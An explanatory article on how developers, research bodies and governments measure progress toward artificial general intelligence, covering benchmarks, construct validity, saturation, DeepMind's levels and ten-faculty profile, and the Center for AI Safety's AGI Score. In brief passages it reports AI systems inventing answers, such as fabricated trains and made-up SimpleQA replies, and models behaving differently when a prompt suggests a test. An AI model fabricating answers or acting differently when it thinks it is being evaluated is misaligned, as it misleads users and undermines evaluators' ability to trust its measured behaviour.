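# How Research Institutions and Governments Evaluate Progress Toward Artificial General Intelligence

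## What does it mean to evaluate AGI, and who does it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches human ability across a wide range of tasks. To evaluate progress toward it, people test AI systems, compare the results with a human standard, and judge how capable and general the systems have become. The evaluators include AI companies, non-profit groups, research institutes, government agencies and international organisations. They disagree about which abilities count, whose performance should set the human standard and which tasks belong in the test, so two evaluators can test the same system and measure different things.

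### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about future arms races. Gubrud meant systems that equal or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can serve "in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. The paper's examples included managing a mine and planning a battle. The systems did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain.

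The phrase spread by another route. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin under the working title "Real AI", and emailed friends to ask for a less controversial title. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Neither man knew of Gubrud's paper at the time. Goertzel dates the exchange to "2002 or so" in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, but *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, gives the year as 2001.

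Gubrud's definition of AGI depends mainly on whether a machine can take over human work, while the book's emphasizes learning new things. The book requires some self-understanding and self-control, the ability to solve varied problems in varied contexts, and the ability to learn to solve problems that the system did not know about when it was built. Current tests still use both ideas, though different institutions use each one.

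Goertzel (2014) concluded that testing whether AGI has been achieved might be fairly easy, for instance by seeing whether a robot can graduate from university, but that measures of partial progress were "more controversial and problematic". Nearly every current programme tries to measure partial progress.

Some researchers reject the idea of general intelligence altogether. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* quotes the psychologist Alison Gopnik as saying, "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." She argues that abilities can conflict, as in young children, who learn quickly and flexibly but are poor long-term planners. This objection weakens the case for a single overall score more than the case for separate ones, because an evaluator who agrees with Gopnik can still measure learning and planning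 individually.

### Which humans, which tasks, which conditions

"Human-level" can refer to different standards. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) finds that the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" does not specify the humans, the tasks, or the conditions of access and effort.

In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers often compare AI with whichever people are easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or paid online workers. They would rather use the whole world population as the reference. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. The same system could score above the median of one group and below the median of another.

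The choice of tasks matters as much. People are good at what their surroundings and culture have trained them for, and bad at large-scale arithmetic, which is trivial for a machine, so a test with a lot of arithmetic will favor machines. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further, arguing that humans are not "general" in any formal sense and that "human-level intelligence" is a sociological comparison, not a definition. That seems right, but such a comparison can still be informative if the evaluator states who took part, which tasks they did and under what conditions. Burnell and colleagues ask evaluators to give people and AI systems the same instructions, response format and tools.

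### From a test to a claim

Shared rules for this kind of work are recent. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance open for comment until March 2026, the US standards agency NIST described consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". The basic steps are simple. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an AI system can plan train journeys.

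An evaluator has to define the ability or quality that a test is meant to measure, which is called its construct. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), drawing on work by Wallach and colleagues, separates the loose everyday idea (the "background concept") from the precise version that a test can target (the "systematised concept"). For planning a train journey, the precise version might be the ability to use a timetable to find a sequence of trains that meets all of a traveller's requirements. Buying tickets and coping with cancellations fall outside this definition, and the evaluator should say so.

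Next, the evaluator writes 800 questions to serve as tasks. Each gives a timetable and a request, such as reaching a certain town before noon with at most one change. A fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule is called a benchmark. The 800 questions cover only a sample of the journeys someone might ask about, and if they all concern one small railway, the result may not hold for a large one.

The evaluator then adjusts the prompts, tools and computing budget so that the test shows what the system can do, a step called elicitation. A vague instruction can make a capable system fail, but an evaluator who keeps rewording the instruction to raise the score may end up with wording that suits only those questions. To avoid this, *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, recommends dividing the questions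 into sets that do not overlap. As a rule of thumb, two to five questions are for inspecting by hand, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the reported score. The train test could divide its questions into sets of 5, 595 and 200.

Scoring involves choices that change the result. If the answer key has "09:15" and the software requires an exact match, "9.15 am" counts as wrong, so the test partly measures formatting. AI systems also give different answers to the same question on different runs, so the evaluator might ask each question ten times. Counting a question as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeds shows whether the system can find the route at all. The average over all ten is more useful to a passenger because it estimates how often the system gets the route right.

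A human baseline is the scores of a defined group of people on the same tasks as the AI system, under the same conditions. For example, a system might outscore 70 of 100 adults who answer the same 200 questions.

The remaining step is to infer the system's ability from its test results. "The system outscored 70 of 100 adults on our timetable questions" reports a result, but readers want a claim about ability, such as "The system plans journeys better than most adults." According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), users and policymakers care whether the system can do mathematics, not about any particular mathematics benchmark.

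Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure, and it determines how far the evidence supports the larger claim. The train test would lack it if the right answer were usually the first train in the timetable, since a system could score well by always choosing the top row. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example, the AIME mathematics exam. Because students take AIME without calculators, its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and success on them would not predict success with larger numbers.

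Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. About 53% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity, 32% made a comparison with a human baseline, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *The Benchmark Trap* goes further than the review and calls many benchmarks "largely useless" because this evidence is missing. A benchmark without published evidence of validity may still be valid, though readers have less reason to trust it.

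Contamination, the presence of test material in a system's training data, can also make a good test misleading. If the evaluator posts the train questions and answers online, the next system may have learned them, and its score will partly reflect recall. Keeping questions private reduces that risk but doesn't stop a system with internet access from searching for answers during the test, which the International Network lists as a separate problem.

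Saturation is the point at which the best systems score so high that a test no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a test as saturated when the top systems are statistically indistinguishable and score near the highest level observed on it. If only the first condition holds, the paper calls the test stagnant. Saturation is also distinct from reaching human level, because several systems may all beat the human group and still differ clearly from one another.

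Their index of saturation compares the gap between the best score $s_1$ and the fifth-best score $s_5$ with the noise one would expect in that gap:

$$S=\exp(-R^2),\qquad R=\frac{s_1-s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}}$$

Here $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of questions, by default the square root of the actual number. Taking the square root keeps very large benchmarks from looking unsaturated merely because of their size. An index near 1 means the gap is small relative to the noise. If the best system gets 98% of the 200 train questions right and the fifth-best gets 95%, the index is about 0.83, which counts as high saturation. If the formula used 200 instead of its square root, the index would be about 0.07, which counts as low.

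That is a large difference for one setting. Akhtar and colleagues tested the same change on 60 real benchmarks and found that their ranking stayed mostly the same (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same category. The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks than for deciding whether one is saturated. They also found that private test sets did little to delay saturation, but the evidence is weak because only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private.

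### Model or system, capability or propensity

A model is the trained network. A system is the model together with its instructions, its tools and the actions it can take. If a system being tested on planning train journeys has access to the web, it may use the railway's journey planner. Its score will then rise even though the railway's software did the planning.

Burnell and colleagues raise the same difficulty with a test of memory for historical events, which becomes a test of searching once the system can go online. They still favour evaluating the whole system, because developers often do not disclose how a product works inside, its parts may be hard to separate, and people will use the complete product. They accept the drawback that the same model will seem more intelligent with better tools, much as a person might with a calculator. Testing the whole system suits someone deciding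 whether to deploy the train planner, but not someone studying planning as an ability, because the web tool removes the need to plan. In both cases, readers can conclude little from a score unless they know which tools the system had.

Evaluators also distinguish what a system can do (its capability) from what it tends to do (its propensity). Suppose a user asks for a train that reaches a town before noon, and there isn't one. The system may be able to work this out but still tend to invent a train instead of saying so. A high score on requests that do have an answer doesn't show how the system usually responds when there is none. Capability and propensity are hard to separate in practice because a model may behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test.

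An uplift study measures the people using the AI system, by testing how much better they perform a task with it than with other available means, such as an internet search.

### Who runs the tests, and what they count

Developers such as Google DeepMind and OpenAI know their own systems best and have the most to gain from a good result. Independent evaluators do not sell the systems they test, but may depend on developers for access to them. Academic and state institutes often pursue their own theory of intelligence. Government bodies mostly look for risks and set standards, and international organisations try to make results comparable across countries.

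The extent of independent checking is disputed. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims rest "entirely" on evaluations by companies or by vendors those companies select. "Entirely" is too strong, since governments also test models. But outsiders cannot always read the results. The US government's testing centre had stopped publishing its research by November 2026, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

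Sorting the institutions by what each one counts as an achievement is more revealing. Aguilera Briones sorts definitions of AGI this way and concludes that three of the best-known each measure a different quantity. Even institutions that count the same kind of thing can divide it differently. Google DeepMind and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, each split general intelligence into ten parts. DeepMind drew up its own list, while Fortune (2026) reported that the Center took its ten from an established theory of human mental abilities.

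| Institution | Type | What it counts | What its tests examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Developer | Ability | Ten mental faculties, against a sample of adults |
| Center for AI Safety | Independent non-profit | Ability | Ten domains from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory |
| OECD | International organisation | Ability and work | AI capabilities beside the abilities that jobs demand |
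| OpenAI | Developer | Work | The quality of output on professional tasks |
| METR | Independent evaluator | Task length | How long a task, in skilled-human time, a system can complete |
| ARC Prize Foundation | Independent non-profit | Learning efficiency | How efficiently a system picks up unfamiliar tasks |
| Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence | State-backed institute | Embodied development | How an AI agent behaves in a simulated home |
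| UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | Government body | Hazard | Harm that a system could enable |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Government body | Hazard | Capabilities of commercial systems that bear on security |
| EU AI Office | Government body | Hazard | Serious risks from general-purpose models |
| International Network | Group of government bodies | No unit of its own | Shared methods of testing |

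Most government programmes do not set out to certify that a system is AGI. The mandate of CAISI, part of NIST, concerns "commercial AI systems". *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* (Keller, Steed and Bergman) gives cybersecurity and biosecurity as examples of what CAISI evaluates. In November 2026 the centre, by then using the initials CAISSI, invited comments on draft guidance about uplift (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

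Another NIST programme evaluates AI models one field at a time. Bennet (2026) reports in *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* that it began in July 2026 with quantum science, genomics and public safety. The programme withholds its test data from the models before testing, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

Official terms can mislead. The summary of NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page that the agency updated in September 2026, covers research, testing, guidelines and standards. It sets no level of ability for a system to reach, though the page's title may suggest a test for superhuman machines.

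The International Network's ten members (nine countries and the European Union) also do narrower work. Britain's AI Security Institute announced the network's first best-practice document in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (July 2026). The document covers automated tests, mostly of capability, and leaves out propensity evaluations, uplift studies and the interpretation of results.

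## How does Google DeepMind measure progress toward AGI?

Google DeepMind has published two schemes for measuring progress toward AGI. "Levels of AGI", from 2023, ranks systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. The cognitive framework of March 2026 divides intelligence into ten abilities and compares a system with a sample of people on each one. It also describes how to build a test, which the 2023 scheme lacked, but much of that test has yet to be built.

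### The levels of 2023

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, compared nine existing definitions of AGI and drew six principles from them. A definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it, so a system needn't be conscious or think like a person to qualify. It should cover both generality and performance. It should require cognitive and metacognitive tasks, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, but not physical ones. It should count what a system could do even if nobody uses it, since legal or ethical objections can keep a capable system out of use. The test tasks should resemble tasks people value in real life (ecological validity), even if other tasks are easier to score. Finally, the definition should set out levels of progress instead of a single endpoint, as the car industry does for driving automation.

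The resulting scheme has two axes. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. Above a "level 0" for tools without AI, such as calculators, there are five levels:

| Level | Performance | Example on a narrow task | General systems, as rated in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
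| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | None |

"Skilled adults" means adults who have the skill being tested, such as those literate and fluent in English for a test of English writing. A general system's level is the minimum it reaches on most tasks, so it may do better on some. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged the leading chatbots competent at short essays and simple coding but only emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics. These ratings were the researchers' estimates rather than results from a common test, and they are now far out of date.

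Autonomy is another dimension, with its own six levels. At the lowest level, a person does everything. At the next four, AI serves as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator and an expert, and at the highest it is an agent that works by itself. More capable AI can work more autonomously, but this is not always desirable. For example, a driving school may want a car with no automation even when fully self-driving cars are on sale.

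Morris and colleagues did not specify how to measure generality, including which tasks to test, what share of them a system must pass, or whether some are compulsory. Suppose a test had 100 tasks and a system matched the median skilled adult on 80 of them. It would be a Competent AGI if "most" means more than half, but not if it means 90%. They expected the right share to be very high but below 100%, because people aren't good at everything either. They also wanted a "living" benchmark that testers would keep adding tasks to, but did not build it. It is easier to show that a system is not an AGI, since an evaluator only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't.

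### Ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues addressed generality by listing abilities instead of tasks. They drew ten "faculties" from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. Eight are basic, and the other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

| Faculty | What it is | Some abilities it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in information from the surroundings | Recognising objects, following speech, understanding text |
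| Generation | Producing outputs | Writing, speaking, moving a robot arm, operating a computer |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters | Ignoring distractions, noticing a sudden change |
| Learning | Acquiring knowledge and skills | Learning from rewards, from practice or by watching others |
| Memory | Storing and retrieving information over time | Knowing facts, recalling events, remembering to do something later |
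| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions | Deduction, analogy, arithmetic |
| Metacognition | Knowing and controlling one's own thinking | Judging how likely an answer is to be right, noticing errors |
| Executive functions | Directing behaviour toward a goal | Planning, suppressing a habit, switching between tasks |
| Problem solving (composite) | Finding solutions in a particular field | Applying mathematics, predicting how objects move, forming scientific hypotheses |
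| Social cognition (composite) | Interpreting social information and responding to it | Inferring what others believe, cooperating, negotiating |

Google DeepMind hypothesizes that these ten abilities cover what a system needs to be both capable and general, and that a system with a serious weakness in any of them would be unable to do some things that most people can do. Social cognition also includes deception and persuasion, so a high score in it could indicate a risk as well as progress.

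Like the 2023 scheme, the framework describes what a system can do, not how it does it. A memory test, for example, measures how much a system retains, for how long and how accurately. Psychologists divide human memory into short-term and long-term stores, but Burnell and colleagues leave out that division because it describes how the brain works and may not apply to AI.

They don't follow this rule everywhere. They say in their appendix that automatic pattern matching typically doesn't count as reasoning, so whether a system is reasoning depends on how it reaches its answer. Two systems could give the same correct answers when only one is reasoning. An evaluator who sees only the answers can set unfamiliar problems to make pattern matching less likely to succeed, but can't rule it out.

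Speed is not one of the ten faculties, because it depends partly on hardware and networks. Evaluators should still record it for every faculty, since a system that fixes a bug in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours. Creativity is not a separate faculty either. Burnell and colleagues think it may be too hard to judge objectively, so they include some abilities that contribute to it, such as switching between ways of thinking.

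### From tasks to a profile

The evaluation protocol has three stages. First, the system attempts a broad set of tasks for each faculty. Each task should target a particular ability, so that a low score points to a specific weakness. The tasks should stay private to prevent contamination, and an independent third party should check both the tasks and the results. The tasks should range from ones that people find easy to ones that challenge the most able people. Their format should also vary, because a system may do well on multiple-choice questions but badly on written answers.

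Next, a large, demographically representative sample of adults does the same tasks. Participants must have at least an upper secondary education because real-world work draws on knowledge that people usually develop by adulthood and through schooling.

This gives a percentile a different meaning than it had in 2023. The earlier scheme compares a system's code with code written by people who can program. Most adults can't program, so in a cross-section of adults even mediocre code could reach a very high percentile. The newer standard is therefore easier to meet for specialist skills, but harder in that it tests for strength in all ten faculties and not just on most tasks.

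In the last stage, the evaluator builds a cognitive profile, which shows the percentage of the human sample that the system outperforms on each faculty. To get one figure per faculty, the evaluator can simply combine the task scores or use a statistical model such as item response theory, which estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together.

Each figure also needs a margin of uncertainty. Burnell and colleagues name three main sources of uncertainty: poorly written or repetitive tasks, tasks that don't isolate the intended faculty, and the tendency of AI systems to answer differently between runs. The margin depends on the size of the human sample too. If a system outperforms 30% of 100 people, sampling error alone gives a 95% margin of about 9 percentage points either way. With 1,000 people, the margin is about 3 points. At the 99th percentile, the result from a sample of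 100 depends on a single person.

Suppose a system scores at the 95th percentile in nine faculties and the 30th in learning. Its average is 88.5, but the protocol doesn't call for averaging across faculties. Because its learning score is below the human median, the framework classes the system as having "significant cognitive weaknesses" and as likely to struggle in at least some real-world situations. The system also fails to match the generality of human intelligence. The 9-point margin wouldn't change this result, since the learning score would still be no higher than the 39th percentile. A system at the 55th percentile in all ten faculties wouldn't be classed this way, despite being much weaker in nine of them.

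Readers can't tell from the verdict which jobs the system would do badly. Burnell and colleagues expect, for example, that a system that can't plan will struggle with long tasks, but they acknowledge that researchers still have to establish how each faculty relates to practical performance.

Most people would fail the same standard. Half of the sample is above the median in any one faculty, but far fewer people are above it in all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, the share would be 1 in 1,024. Human abilities tend to be positively correlated, so the real share would be higher. It would be 1 in 11 if scores were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of faculties. Under the same assumptions, a system exactly at the median in every faculty would beat only 1 person in 11 on all ten.

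So a score below the median in one faculty isn't evidence that a system lacks the kind of general intelligence that people have. Morris and colleagues had already observed that individuals are generally intelligent despite uneven performance. The 2026 standard makes more sense as a test of whether one system covers the range of things people in general can do.

The paper's three charts profile hypothetical systems: one with clear weaknesses, one above the human median in every area, and one above everyone in the sample. The researchers write that even a real system at the 99th percentile in all ten areas would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample is likely to capture the full range of human ability. As of early December 2026, DeepMind does not appear to have published a measured profile of a real system.

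### Building the missing tests

Measuring a system's profile requires good tests for every faculty, and Burnell and colleagues found the largest gaps in tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. On 17 March 2026, DeepMind opened a competition on Kaggle, a data-science contest platform, to fill those gaps. The prizes totalled $200,000, with $10,000 for each of the top two entries in all five categories and $25,000 for each of the four best entries overall. Entrants had until 16 April, and DeepMind scheduled the results for 1 June.

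One of the $25,000 prizes went to GAUGE, a test of whether AI models recognise their own uncertainty, according to nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*. Its main complaint is that another winning entry was transparently AI-generated. This is weak evidence against the competition, because the article is an opinion piece that relies on online forum comments and doesn't name the entry. A test that an AI wrote could also still be valid. It would matter more whether the judges checked that the winning tests measure what they are supposed to.

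In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, zxsimon describes Turn Bench, a set of simple turn-based games that was a winner in the executive functions category. In the Farm Games, the player either gathers resources directly or spends several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. The goal changes partway through, and the player may need a new strategy. In one run, Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, had spent five days of game time on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It called this "a critical mistake" but kept building.

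The Battle Games pit two teams of three creatures against each other, and the player has to work out which creatures are strong against which. Five people tried the games and found them easy, while some leading models struggled. That suggests a weakness in those models, but five testers aren't a representative sample, so the result can't show what percentile of human performance the models reach. The games are also online for anyone to play, whereas DeepMind's protocol calls for private tests.

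Turn Bench's full test had 800 scenarios, and a game could last more than 20 turns, with paragraphs of reasoning at each one. To save computing time, the software awards a win in the Farm Games as soon as the model switches to the right strategy. zxsimon found that models that switched correctly almost always went on to win, but the score still reflects the decision to change strategy more than the ability to carry out the new one.

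zxsimon also considered how to test metacognition, and distrusted the obvious method of asking a model how confident it is, because the model may not act on the number it gives. A bet would be more revealing. Suppose a correct answer wins 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and declining to answer scores nothing. A player who wants the highest expected score should answer only when the chance of being right is above 75%. Whether the model answers then indicates its confidence, provided that it is trying to maximise its score and has no particular liking for risk.

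*Prajna-Bench* (raman369ai, 2026), another metacognition entry, reported results in April 2026 for seven models, each of which answered 100 questions in three separate runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest at 0.58, and Gemma-3-27B scored lowest at 0.30. These scores rank the models against one another, but they don't provide a profile. Without a human sample on the same questions, nobody can tell whether 0.58 is above or below the human median.

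DeepMind's next public test, Humanity's First Exam, checks whether a model answers simple, everyday questions correctly every time (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) announced the set of 544 prompts on 24 November 2026. A model with a 95% chance of answering a question correctly would get it right ten times in a row only about 60% of the time, if the attempts are independent. DeepMind is offering another $50,000 in prizes to people who find tasks that leading models still get wrong. The exam could help to put error margins on a profile, but reliability is not itself one of the ten faculties.

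### Do human faculties fit machines?

The evidence for the ten faculties comes from research on humans. Studies of patients, for example, suggest that the brain uses partly separate processes to detect the basic features of an image, such as edges and colours, and to recognise objects. An AI model doesn't have the same anatomy, so its abilities may divide differently.

A person who can't spell out a word on the page in front of them probably has trouble reading. Burnell and colleagues connect language models' spelling mistakes to how the models receive text, which is in chunks that often contain several letters. The same error therefore has a different cause in a model, and an evaluator who interprets it as a human error could look for the wrong remedy.

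zxsimon goes further and doubts that language models have cognitive abilities at all. On this view, human and machine intelligence correspond roughly when one looks only at behaviour, and the correspondence breaks down when one looks inside.

Burnell and colleagues concede much of this. They think some parts of human cognition probably don't matter for AI, and they point to machine abilities that people lack, such as sensing distance with lasers. They call the list a starting point and expect later versions to include new kinds of ability. They also describe only what systems can do, which answers part of the objection. Human abilities are a sensible checklist for testing whether a machine can do what people do, however it works inside, but they are less reliable for explaining why it fails.

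Explaining failure also requires tests that isolate one faculty at a time, and the framework's definitions make this difficult. Working memory, the ability to hold and manipulate information while pursuing a goal, is an executive function that also draws on memory, attention and sometimes reasoning. Learning and memory are so closely related that Burnell and colleagues doubt whether evaluators can always separate them. Some failures can still be traced to one or the other. A system that recalls old facts but can't take in new ones has a learning problem, while one that learns a fact and later loses it has a memory problem.

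A Battle Game from Turn Bench shows the difficulty in practice. The model Qwen3-30B found an ideal matchup on its third turn but kept retesting its other creatures. When it committed, around turn 13, the strengths and weaknesses reversed, and it didn't adapt. zxsimon attributes this to weak working memory combined with inflexibility, but poor planning would explain the wasted turns equally well. A version of the game without the reversal would help, because the difference between a model's two scores would measure flexibility better than either score alone.

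Burnell and colleagues address the problem by calling for several tasks in different formats for each faculty, and by counting imperfect isolation as a source of uncertainty. Varied formats should cancel out the quirks of particular tasks, but they won't help if every task for a faculty also depends on the same second ability, such as reading long instructions.

### Tools and surrounding software

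DeepMind prefers to test a whole system, including the software around the model, and that software can greatly change the score. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which systems explore unfamiliar environments without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with standard software that works for any developer's model, and 99.9% with software that kept its reasoning from one request to the next. In DeepMind's terms, the same model could appear to have a weakness in memory or learning when tested only with the standard software.

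Burnell and colleagues ask that people and AI systems be given the same tools. This is straightforward for a calculator or a search engine, but harder for the software that preserved Astra's reasoning, since people remember their own thoughts between moves without it. The higher score is arguably fairer for comparing Astra with a person, while the lower one is better for comparing models from different developers under a common setup.

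The wording of the prompt matters too. zxsimon worried that models were not performing as well as they could in Turn Bench, and would have liked to report results over a range of prompts instead of a single score. Morris and colleagues had raised a similar problem with the image generator DALL-E 2, which they rated Expert in principle but thought might be only Competent in practice, because most users couldn't write prompts that produced its best images.

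One way to deal with surrounding software is to measure its effect directly. *Gubernaut* (2026), a paper about a controller that developers can add to an AI agent, uses the ten faculties to describe what the controller changes, not to give the agent an absolute profile. This more modest use of the framework doesn't need a human sample, but it can't show how close the agent is to human level. For decisions about whether to release a product, Burnell and colleagues say that cognitive tests can't replace trials of the complete system on the work it will do.

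The percentile scale also has a ceiling, because any two systems that outperform everyone in the sample on a faculty get the same result, however far apart they are. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists this as an open problem in AI measurement and calls for tests of general ability that don't stop at human level and need little or no human input. DeepMind's framework can't meet the requirement on human input, because every percentile depends on people taking the test.

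## Can human intelligence tests give an AI an "AGI score"?

Unlike Google DeepMind, the Center for AI Safety started from a list of abilities that psychologists had already derived from test results, and used it to build a single figure, the AGI Score. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports scores of 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5, with 100% signifying AGI. Such a score is easy to calculate, but its meaning depends on the choice of pass marks, weights and averaging method, which research on people can't settle for machines.

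### How psychologists mapped human abilities

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, and in 1904 Charles Spearman proposed that a single general ability, *g*, explained it. But some groups of tests correlate more closely with each other than with the rest. To find these groups, psychologists use factor analysis, a statistical method for identifying a few underlying variables, or factors, that could explain the correlations among many tests.

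Suppose 1,000 adults take three tests of knowledge (vocabulary, history and current affairs) and three tests with shapes (rotating objects, folding paper and solving mazes). Scores on tests of the same kind correlate at 0.7, while scores on tests of different kinds correlate at 0.3. Factor analysis would find two broad abilities, knowledge and visual processing. The 0.3 correlation between the two kinds suggests that they share something more general, and each test also measures a narrow ability of its own.

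In 1993 the psychologist John Carroll published an analysis of more than 460 datasets. He arranged human abilities in three levels, with dozens of narrow ones at the bottom, eight broad ones in the middle and *g* at the top. Raymond Cattell and John Horn had developed a similar theory without *g*. According to *Giftedness* (2026), a review of theories of exceptional ability, Kevin McGrew combined the two theories in 1997, which led to the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory. A later version of CHC has 16 broad abilities.

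The theory is influential but still changing. *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* (McGrew, 2023) recommended treating it as a family of related theories. McGrew later co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*.

Psychologists also disagree about why the correlations exist. *A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures* (McGrew, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) discusses two explanations other than a general ability. In process overlap theory, different tests correlate because they draw on some of the same mental processes. In dynamic mutualism, abilities help one another to develop, as when a larger vocabulary makes it easier to learn from books.

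Factor analysis works on differences between people, so it can't detect an ability that everyone has to the same degree. Nearly all healthy adults can remember meeting a new colleague yesterday, so psychologists would learn very little from testing this, but the same test can be hard for an AI system.

### From the theory to a score

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They divide this into ten domains worth 10 points each, and each domain into narrower abilities with their own points.

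The domains follow CHC's broad abilities, with some changes. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 abilities, including smell, touch and control of movement. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out the physical abilities because they want to assess the mind rather than sensors or limbs. They include tasks such as generating short videos, which most people couldn't do without tools.

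Aguilera Briones distinguishes CHC theory, which originated independently of AI, from later decisions about how to adapt the tests, weight them and certify a result. The distinction is useful because decades of human data support the theory but not those decisions.

Most of the abilities have a pass mark. For science, a system gets full credit if it scores 5, the top grade, in two subjects on the Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which are American exams for secondary-school students. For inductive reasoning, the evaluator uses Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which the test taker works out the rule behind a pattern of shapes. The system attempts them once as images and once in words. Each version is worth 1 point if the system reaches the 50th percentile of people and 2 points if it reaches the 90th.

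Passing a benchmark is usually necessary for the points but not sufficient. Evaluators should also reword the questions, in case the system has memorised the originals. Much depends on their judgement, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may give different scores.

The pass marks reflect different standards for a well-educated adult. A 5 on an AP exam often puts a student in roughly the top 20% of those who take it. Full marks on Raven's puzzles require a score in the top 10%, while the fluency tests require only the level of a typical well-educated adult. Full marks in mathematics require multivariate calculus, which many graduates have never studied.

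Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every area, not just someone with a degree. Most graduates would presumably score lower. But the paper gives no human scores for the whole set of tests, so readers can't tell how far a system scoring 57% falls below an ordinary graduate. Having people take the same tests, as DeepMind's protocol does, would show the gap.

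### What GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored

Each domain is worth 10 points, and the total is the AGI Score.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain the causes of the Thirty Years' War | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve arithmetic word problems | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Sort cards by a rule that changes without warning | 0 | 7 |
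| Working memory | Watch a film and answer simple questions about it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a stranger's hobby two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, and avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Say what is missing from a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech and repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
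| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Twelve of those points came from handling images and sound (10 in the visual and auditory domains and 2 in working memory), for which GPT-4 had scored none. Another 13 came from mathematics and reasoning.

The pass marks can hide progress. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports results for part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 43.8%, GPT-5 scored 70.8% and people averaged 88.9%. The pass mark is 80%, so GPT-5 got no points for its improvement. GPT-5 also invented answers to more than 30% of the questions on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, where the limit is 5%. It therefore got none of the 4 points for accurate retrieval, and neither would a system that invented 6% of its answers.

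Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage. In one test, the evaluator introduces several fictional people, each with a name, an occupation and a hobby. After 48 hours' worth of other experiences, the evaluator opens a new session and asks which of them is the botanist. In another, the system must still follow a user's preference about commas a week later, without a reminder.

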